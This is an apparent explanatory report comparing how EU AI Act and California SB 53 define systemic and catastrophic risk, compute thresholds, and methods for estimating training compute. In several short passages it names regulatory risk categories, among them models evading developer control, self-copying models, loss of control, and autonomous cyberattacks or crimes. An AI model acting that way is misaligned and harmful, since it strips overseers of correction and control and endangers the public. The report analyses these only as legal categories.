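# Systemic-risk classification of frontier AI developers in EU and California law

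## Background: the laws and the terms they use

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both give developers of the most advanced AI models duties that other companies do not have. The AI Act classifies certain models as posing "systemic risk" and places these duties on whoever puts such a model on the EU market. SB 53 instead classifies developers, based on how much computation they use to train a model and on their revenue. It never uses the term "systemic risk" and refers instead to "catastrophic risk", which means roughly mass casualties or a billion dollars of property damage.

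California law has no category of "systemic-risk developer", and strictly speaking neither does EU law, which applies the systemic-risk label to models. If a company offered ten models in Europe and two of them posed systemic risk, the heavier duties would apply only to those two. California classifies the company instead, but most of SB 53's requirements apply only if a large company has also built a model above the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

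### Models, systems and providers

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as repeated adjustment, in which a computer runs data through the model and changes the parameters a little each time, until the model does its task better. Many AI models do only one job. The bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), gives the example of the model that suggests the next show to a Netflix user. The model behind ChatGPT, by contrast, can draft a contract, translate a letter or write a computer program with the same parameters, and other companies can build products on top of it.

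The AI Act calls the second kind a "general-purpose AI model". Under *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, such a model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream products. SB 53 uses "foundation model" for nearly the same thing. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines it as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini fit both descriptions.

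The EU definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. SB 53 has no such exception. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or has begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, even if they have not released the model.

The EU counterpart of the developer is the "provider", meaning a person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

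The AI Act also has a separate, much longer set of rules for AI *systems*. A system is what a user interacts with, usually a model together with an interface. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. According to the European Commission, an agent will normally contain a general-purpose model and will also be a system, so both sets of rules can apply.

The AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The reason is partly historical. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, prohibiting some uses and classing others as "high-risk". Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on general-purpose models later. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on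 regulation, traces the addition to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the negotiations. A model that can do almost anything has no single use for a regulator to grade, so lawmakers chose to go by the amount of computation used to train it.

### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent.

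A FLOP count is the total number of floating-point operations performed, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or data centre performs them. The two are easy to confuse, and the Assembly committee's analysis did so by spelling out FLOP as "floating-point operations per second". Read literally, that definition would make the threshold apply to a computer's speed instead of the total computation used in a training run.

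Heim and Koessler use an example to show how the two quantities relate. An Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI companies used in the early 2020s, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying this by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the model's training compute.

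The same arithmetic shows how much hardware it takes to reach the legal thresholds. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly a thousand A100s running for a year. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high, so reaching it takes roughly ten thousand A100s running for a year. Real training runs need more chips than this, because no chip keeps up its rated speed the whole time. In 2024, when Heim and Koessler wrote, the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it would grow from the EU's threshold to California's in about twenty months.

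### Why lawmakers wanted a test that works before release

Both laws are about what models can do, and a count of arithmetic operations is at best an indirect sign of that. Testing capability directly is difficult because nobody can test a model before it exists, and even a finished model may have abilities that its makers missed. *Recital 111* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

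Some precautions are too late by then. The clearest case is a model whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, since the developer cannot recall the copies. *Recital 112* on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes this point about open-source releases and also explains why compute is a convenient measure. Training a large model takes a lot of planning, and the developer has to set aside the computers in advance. It can therefore know before training ends that the model will cross the threshold, and tell the AI Office, the EU's supervisor, early.

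California's lawmakers had the same concern. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether a person can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will cover them. The department must also consider how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A company meets the revenue test if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so the revenue that determines the result for a given year is already fixed on 1 January.

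Heim and Koessler compared compute with the alternatives. Direct estimates of risk and tests of a model's capabilities would track danger more closely, but they are much harder to carry out and come late. The number of users is unknown before release. Compute is easy to calculate, an outside party such as a cloud company can check it, and a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Still, Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as the sole basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must finally take.

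### Thresholds, presumptions and designations

Any fixed threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The EU and California handle these errors differently, and the difference lies in three legal tools.

Under California law, a developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a foundation model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. This classification requires no official decision, and the statute provides no procedure for seeking an exemption on the grounds that the model is harmless.

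The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption, which is a legal conclusion that holds once a stated fact is shown, unless the party concerned rebuts it. If a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, it is presumed under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That puts it in the systemic-risk class. The provider can try to show that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters did not expect many to succeed.

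The European Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk whatever its training compute, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already in the class, based on criteria in an annex to the Act such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

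Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that performs only moderately well. In the EU the presumption applies, though the provider may try to rebut it. In California the model is below the threshold and doesn't affect the company's status. Suppose another company finds a much better training method and produces a remarkable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission can still designate the model, and Article 51 also covers it directly if suitable tests show high-impact capabilities. In California this model doesn't affect the company's status either, because no state body has a power of designation. A company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a poor model is still a frontier developer under California law.

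The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The test is rigid, but it gives developers certainty, because they can work out their status from an operation count and a set of accounts without waiting for anyone's judgement.

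### From the 2023 executive order to 2026

California's figure of 10^26 comes from a federal measure that is no longer in force. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" foundation models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order set the reporting threshold at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary defined technical conditions to replace them.

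The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but some of its wording remains in the AI Act and SB 53. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation in exactly the same words as the order, and SB 53 uses the same 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

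The main dates are these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 12 July 2024: the EU publishes the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, though the Commission cannot yet fine those providers.
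- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, the date that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin.

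The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, calls for classified benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities. The order also asks companies to let the government examine these models before release, but participation is voluntary. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer.

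### The regulators

In the EU, the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Article 3 defines the office as a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and every reference to the AI Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The Commission therefore receives providers' notifications, designates models and enforces the rules. It must also amend the compute threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and its summary page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

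Three state bodies carry out California's law. Frontier developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large frontier developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they run internally. The Attorney General receives reports from whistleblowers and is the only official who can sue for the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the definitions.

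Under SB 53, companies decide for themselves whether they meet the definition of a frontier developer, and none of the three is assigned to decide it for them. If a company gets it wrong, the statute's remedy is a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

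## The harms the laws have in view: systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Training compute largely determines which companies the two laws cover. The harms those companies must guard against depend on how Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines "systemic risk" and how SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk". The European definition is broad, and vague enough that lawyers disagree about its purpose. The Californian one consists mostly of numbers and lists, and leaves out many harms.

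### Article 3(65), part by part

The AI Act defines systemic risk in a single phrase of nearly sixty words. In the European Commission's edition of Article 3, the phrase has four parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable.
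- Those effects must fall on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's provider to the companies that build products on the model, and on to their customers.

Reach and negative effects are alternative sources of market impact, so on a literal reading, a risk whose impact comes from reach alone doesn't need to involve any of the listed harms.

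Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, but it does not name any particular ability, such as writing malware or designing a virus. The standard is relative, so it rises whenever the best models improve. The Commission confirmed in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it does not have a fixed level of capabilities in mind.

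A model that leads the field in January may therefore fall short of the standard by December without changing, even though just as many people use it and it can do the same damage. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this the "moving target problem". They add that if progress stalled, it would be unclear which models were the most advanced.

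Most of the difficulty in Article 3(65) comes from the word "specific". If the "risk" that a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack means the whole category of cyberattacks, it isn't specific to the most advanced models, because older ones can help too. Almost nothing would then count as systemic. But "specific" might only require that the most advanced models have the relevant ability, even if every other model has it as well. In that case, nearly any harm a chatbot can do would qualify, because even the ability to write fluent text would be enough.

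Hacker and colleagues would prefer the generous reading but conclude that the law doesn't support it. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense for abilities that all models share. They adopt an intermediate reading based on the Act's definition of "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. On this reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if it is significantly higher in them than in less advanced ones. In their example, old and new models may both give some help with biological weapons, but the risk is systemic if the new ones help an attacker much more. *Recital 110* in the European Commission's edition fits this reading, since it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach.

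A risk can therefore be high in absolute terms and still not count as systemic. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, are a test case. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study of two models, now long out of date, in which the more advanced one made fewer errors. GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 29%, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. The risk could be called systemic only on the argument that a better model's remaining errors are more convincing and so do more harm, which Hacker and colleagues think works "at best" narrowly.

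They apply the requirement more loosely to other risks. They count large-scale discrimination as systemic partly because people use the most advanced models more widely, although they find the evidence on model size and bias mixed. They also count climate damage, because those models consume more energy. Wide use and energy consumption are not capabilities in any ordinary sense, so the requirement excludes little when applied this way.

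The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice took a stricter view. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said the core of the definition is that the risk must be specific to frontier capabilities. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have its duties, and they wanted the European Commission to say clearly that those duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The Commission's public explanation is looser, describing systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact".

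A definition that covers only frontier models misses some serious harms. Hacker and colleagues give the example of "nudification" tools, which use image models that are not at the frontier to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. EU lawmakers dealt with this harm outside the systemic-risk rules, by extending the Act's list of prohibited practices in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new prohibition covers AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. It applies regardless of how the model ranks in capability.

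On a narrow reading of the market requirement, only economic damage would count, yet the harm from a rigged election or a racist hiring tool may barely show up in trade figures. The requirement's wording may come from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which law creates the market and fundamental rights are part of its structure, so a large-scale violation of rights is also an impact on the market. This reading is a stretch, and they concede that the wording is "not conclusive". They would like lawmakers to delete the requirement.

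### What the Act took from banking and platform law

The term "systemic risk" was used in finance long before it appeared in AI law. Suppose Bank A fails while owing money to Banks B and C. They take losses, their depositors panic and withdraw their savings, and both banks fail, bringing down Bank D, which had lent to them. Bank D may have done nothing reckless. Bank failures spread in roughly this way in the 1930s, and after the 2008 crisis the EU wrote the concept into financial law. Its 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, as Hacker and colleagues quote it, concerns disruption "in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. They also cite a standard academic definition by Kaufman and Scott, which concerns breakdowns of a whole system rather than of its parts.

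The AI Act kept financial regulation's reference to the EU's market and the idea that harm spreads, but Article 3(65) doesn't name any network whose collapse would be the harm. It locates the cause in the capabilities of models instead of the connections between institutions. A provider therefore has to examine what its own model can do, whereas a banking supervisor examines who owes money to whom. Hacker and colleagues think this contradicts decades of research on systemic risk, which focused on interactions between components.

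The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the other precedent. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- harms connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

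The DSA does not define systemic risk. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues complain that its open-ended list lets political pressure and bargaining with the platforms determine what the term means.

Article 3(65) and the DSA both take reach into account and cover several of the same harms, including those to public health, public security and fundamental rights. Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to have a significant impact on the EU market. Under the DSA, a platform's duties depend on its number of users and not on whether its technology is the most advanced, so an old platform stays in the class for as long as it has enough users. The DSA has no market-impact requirement, although both laws rest on Article 114.

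The DSA addresses harm that spreads from user to user on a platform, while the AI Act addresses harm that spreads from a model into the products that companies build on it. A chatbot inside a social network can spread harm in both ways. Recital 118 of the AI Act therefore presumes that a platform's risk management under the DSA also fulfils the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover.

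### Does a model have to pose a systemic risk to be in the class?

Under Article 51(1) of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it meets "any of the following conditions": it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Neither condition refers to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). That definition may add a further condition, which a highly capable model might fail, or it may merely describe what is worrying about models already in the class.

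Hacker and colleagues argue for the further condition. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Read alone, Article 51(1)(a) makes high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification.
2. Every model among the most advanced would then be in the class, including one that for some reason, such as near-perfect guardrails, posed no systemic risk.
3. The purpose of the class is to control systemic risk, so it would be pointless to include such a model. (The paper leaves this step mostly implicit.)
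4. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately, and the definition requires significant harm and propagation at scale as well as high-impact capabilities.
5. High-impact capabilities are therefore necessary for classification but not sufficient.

The contrary reading relies on the plain words of Article 51, under which a model that meets one condition "shall be classified". According to Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". On this reading, lawmakers had already made the judgement about risk when they chose capabilities as the test. Article 3(65) still matters because it defines which risks a provider is to assess once its model is classified. The Commission's guidelines follow this reading and treat a model as classified from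 the moment it meets either condition.

The guidelines also undermine the guardrail example. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safety measures as grounds for leaving a model out of the class. In its view, a model with such measures still poses systemic risks, and the measures are how the provider manages them. That seems sensible, because otherwise a company could cite its safety measures to escape the duty to maintain them.

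But *Article 52* in the European Commission's consolidated text gives Hacker and colleagues better support, because it lets a provider argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk. A provider could not make that argument if capabilities alone determined whether a model poses systemic risk.

The provisions fit together best if high-impact capabilities put a model in the class by default and the absence of systemic risk is an exception that the provider has to prove. Article 52(3) supports this reading, because a model stays in the class if its provider cannot demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. In practice, the dispute is about the burden of proof. If Article 3(65) were a separate condition, the Commission might have to establish harm, market impact and propagation for every model it wanted to regulate.

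Hacker and colleagues would rather rewrite the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models should carry extra duties. Lawmakers could still limit the duties to models above a certain compute, capability or company size. They would do so to spare small firms or to have a clear rule, without implying that other models cannot cause systemic harm.

### Carey's objection: a name for not knowing

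Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, doubts that better drafting would solve the problem. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in the AI Act stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. Researchers have documented how financial crises happen, whereas Carey calls the systemic risks of AI models "speculative, diffuse" and bound up with the society around them.

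Carey also contrasts finance and AI by where the risk comes from. Financial systemic risk arises inside the system, while the risks of AI models arise both inside the models and from their interaction with society. Hacker and colleagues, however, say that financial shocks can come from inside or outside the system. The two accounts are compatible if the shock is treated separately from its spread. For example, a war can start a banking crisis from outside, but the losses then spread through connections between banks.

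Carey draws three consequences from the uncertainty, one of which is that it becomes a permanent feature of the law. Carey's example comes from EU fisheries law. Regulators set rules for the mesh size of fishing nets because scientists thought that letting small fish escape would protect stocks, but scientists later came to suspect that taking the large fish damaged the breeding stock. A law based on unsettled science has to keep changing as the science does, and companies cannot easily plan around a rule that lawmakers designed to change.

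Model developers also partly decide what counts as systemic risk. Article 3(65) is so general that the details are left to a voluntary code, which developers helped to shape, and to developers' assessments of their own models. Carey expects developers to favour risks that engineers can measure.

The last consequence is a gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems, the products that companies build with those models. The systemic-risk duties fall on model providers, but people are harmed by the products. Companies that provide these products have far lighter duties unless the products fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

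Carey is right that a figure like 10^25 FLOP doesn't identify the harms lawmakers fear, but Recital 110 does, listing major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, weapons, offensive hacking, disinformation, and models that copy themselves. (Carey also mistakes FLOP for a measure of speed, as the California bill analysis did, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) Lawmakers could not have removed the uncertainty by drafting more carefully, because nobody knew the answers. The Code of Practice invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Carey does not propose leaving the models unregulated.

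The point about delegation is better supported, although independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the safety chapter, with feedback from providers and civil society. The final Code also reduces the blind spot slightly, because its signatories recognise that a risk assessment should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

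The Code turns Article 3(65) into a procedure that a company can follow. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories first compile a list of possible systemic risks from five broad types, which match the harms in the definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each systemic risk they identify, they develop scenarios of how it could come about in the real world. Four risks are compulsory. Providers must always assess them, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, whatever else they find:

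- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Recital 110 describes the worry as models lowering the barriers to developing, acquiring or using such weapons.
- Loss of control, where a model acts against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it.
- Cyber offence, which includes help with finding weaknesses in software and exploiting them.
- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model, or the model itself acts, to distort what people believe or do.

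A provider also has to consider the sources of a risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* distinguishes between a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to hallucinate) and its affordances (such as access to tools). A model with the knowledge to attack a power grid is more worrying if it can also run code on the internet.

To judge whether some other risk is systemic, the Code repeats the requirements of Article 3(65) and adds features that strengthen the case. Hacker and colleagues list dependence on capabilities, dependence on reach, speed, compounding effects, difficulty of reversal and asymmetric impact, where a few people or events can cause outsized harm. Several of these features are also typical of financial crises, so the Code restores some of what Article 3(65) left out.

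The choice of the four compulsory risks was a compromise. During the negotiations, some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention to harms such as discrimination, which are more likely in the near term but whose costs are harder for companies to estimate. The compulsory list mostly reflects the first group's priorities. The Code lists discrimination and environmental damage as matters to consider, and fundamental rights are one of its five broad types of risk, but a provider has more freedom to conclude that these don't amount to a systemic risk. A busy safety team will probably spend most of its time on the four compulsory risks.

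### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will contribute materially to either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property losses. The property can be intangible, so the losses need not involve physical damage.

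The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or behaves without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

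The single-incident condition keeps out harms that add up slowly. Suppose a model defrauds 100,000 people of $20,000 each. The total is $2 billion, but whether this is one incident or 100,000 depends on how a court would treat a long campaign, and the statute has no rule for that. (The phrase "arising from a single incident" comes right after the words about property, so a lawyer might try to argue that it doesn't apply to deaths. But then the list of pathways wouldn't apply to deaths either, which can't be what the Legislature meant.)

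Because of the oversight condition, the second pathway doesn't apply if a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a hospital network and directs it closely throughout, since the criminal is providing meaningful human supervision. The Code's cyber-offence risk does cover this case, because it includes help to human attackers. California's exclusion is slightly surprising, because the Legislature listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of "malicious uses" in its own findings.

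SB 53 also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information a model outputs, if the public can get that information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

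In California, whether a company is a frontier developer depends only on training compute. The law uses catastrophic risk to define what the covered companies must assess, disclose and report, and also to define a "critical safety incident". California therefore already has the separation that Hacker and colleagues recommend for the EU, and the dispute about Article 3(65) could not arise there.

### Three cases

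Both laws clearly cover the risk that a frontier model helps a small group grow and release a dangerous pathogen. The Code requires providers to assess this risk, and it is the first pathway in SB 53, provided the help is at expert level and more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are a foreseeable result. Only the EU's requirement of propagation along the value chain is awkward to apply, because a pathogen spreads between people rather than through a supply chain. Presumably the dangerous capability spreads along the chain instead, since any product built on the model may inherit it.

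The laws could still disagree about a less dramatic version. If a model only repeats what is in a published textbook, SB 53 excludes the information, and the EU definition probably does too, because the most advanced models add nothing that lesser ones couldn't. If no book explains a certain laboratory step but last year's models did, SB 53 still counts the new model's help, because its exclusion applies only to information available from sources other than foundation models. In the EU, on the reading that Hacker and colleagues think correct, that help may not count, because older models pose about the same risk. As models improve, a growing amount of dangerous knowledge could count under SB 53 but not under EU law.

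The laws differ more sharply on mass manipulation of voters. A political group might use a model to hold private, persuasive conversations with ten million people and swing a national election. Recital 110 mentions negative effects on democratic processes, and harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four risks. Article 3(65) still sets two conditions. The model must raise the risk well above that posed by older models, for example by persuading better or more cheaply, and there must be a reason to count a swung election as an impact on the Union market. The Code's drafters evidently thought that both conditions could be met.

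Under SB 53, the same events are not a catastrophic risk. Nobody has died, an election result is not property in the ordinary sense, and deceiving voters is not among the listed crimes. This holds whether the model reached ten thousand voters or every voter in California. Even if the model had escaped its developer's control to deceive them, the law would still require the casualties or the billion dollars in property damage.

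For the third case, suppose that thousands of hospitals, insurers and payment companies have built their services on one model, and a faulty update makes it give wrong answers for two days. Payments fail, and hospitals postpone operations. Hacker and colleagues call this a "single-model" systemic risk. It is the closest of the three to the original idea of systemic risk in finance, where many institutions are exposed to one point of failure. The losses could reach $10 billion, but SB 53 does not cover this case because the model has not helped with a weapon, committed anything resembling a listed crime or evaded anyone's control.

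The EU definition fits the case better, though still imperfectly. The case plainly involves reach, market impact and propagation along the value chain, and Recital 110 mentions disruption of critical sectors and chain reactions that could affect an entire field of activity. The obstacle is again the word "specific". A mediocre model with the same customers would have caused the same two days of disruption, so the risk comes from dependence on the model and has little to do with how advanced it is. A provider could argue that the most advanced models attract the most customers, but by the same loose reasoning popularity would count as a capability. The Code's four compulsory risks also omit the failure of a widely used model, so an assessment covers it only if the provider identifies it under one of the broader types. For a popular model behind the frontier, the Commission's power to designate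 models is more promising, because the Commission can then consider the number of users.

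## How training compute is measured and counted

Both laws depend on a count of operations, which developers generally estimate rather than measure directly. Developers also have to work out which operations to count, because making a model involves failed experiments, tests and helper models as well as the main training run. The AI Act contains little on either task, but an annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models covers both. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. SB 53 has one sentence on what to count and nothing on how to estimate it.

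### Estimating from the hardware

One method starts from the chips that did the work:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips actually reached.

If the developer used several kinds of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each kind. If it added chips partway through training, it calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

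The Commission applies the formula to an unnamed image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. N × L is therefore 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the result is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is an assumption, and at 35% the same chip-hours would give 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Estimating from the architecture

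The other method counts the model's operations. It multiplies the number of full passes in training by the number of operations in each one. A full pass consists of a forward pass, in which the model processes some data and makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training software works out how each parameter contributed to the error.

There is a shortcut for dense transformers. The transformer is the design behind most language models, and "dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For these models:

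C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the rough number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four.

A token counts toward D each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A smaller model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22.

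The shortcut leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a long text to one another. According to a footnote in the guidelines, this work is negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens that the model processes at once. Any modern language model exceeds that threshold by a factor of thousands. The footnote looks like a drafting slip, because the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite applies the condition to the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), which is usually in the thousands. A developer that trains on very long documents could meet the Commission's condition and still badly underestimate its compute.

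### Two worked examples

Take a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The hardware method should give about the same answer. If the developer used 16,000 Nvidia H100s at 40% utilisation, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run would take about 69 days, or 6 million seconds. Putting those four numbers into the first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25.

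The second example is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of the network consists of parts called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Different tokens go to different experts, so all the experts get trained, but each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, called the "active" parameters. P has to be the number of active parameters, because the other experts perform no operations on that token.

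Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The model is below both thresholds. Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 and put it above both. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models the shortcut is meant for. For a mixture-of-experts model, the provider has to apply the general rule and count the operations in each pass.

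### The permitted error

Under the Commission's guidelines, providers may estimate training compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that lies entirely between the two thresholds.

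The permitted margin of error matters more near a threshold. A provider whose best estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the EU threshold, without exceeding that margin. Under the guidelines, the threshold still applies to such a provider, and any provider whose estimate falls below it should keep monitoring actual compute use during and after training. SB 53 has no margin of error.

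Each operation counts as one, whatever the precision of the numbers, even though multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit ones. A developer that switches to less precise arithmetic can therefore perform more operations on the same chips and reach the threshold sooner.

### What "cumulative" includes

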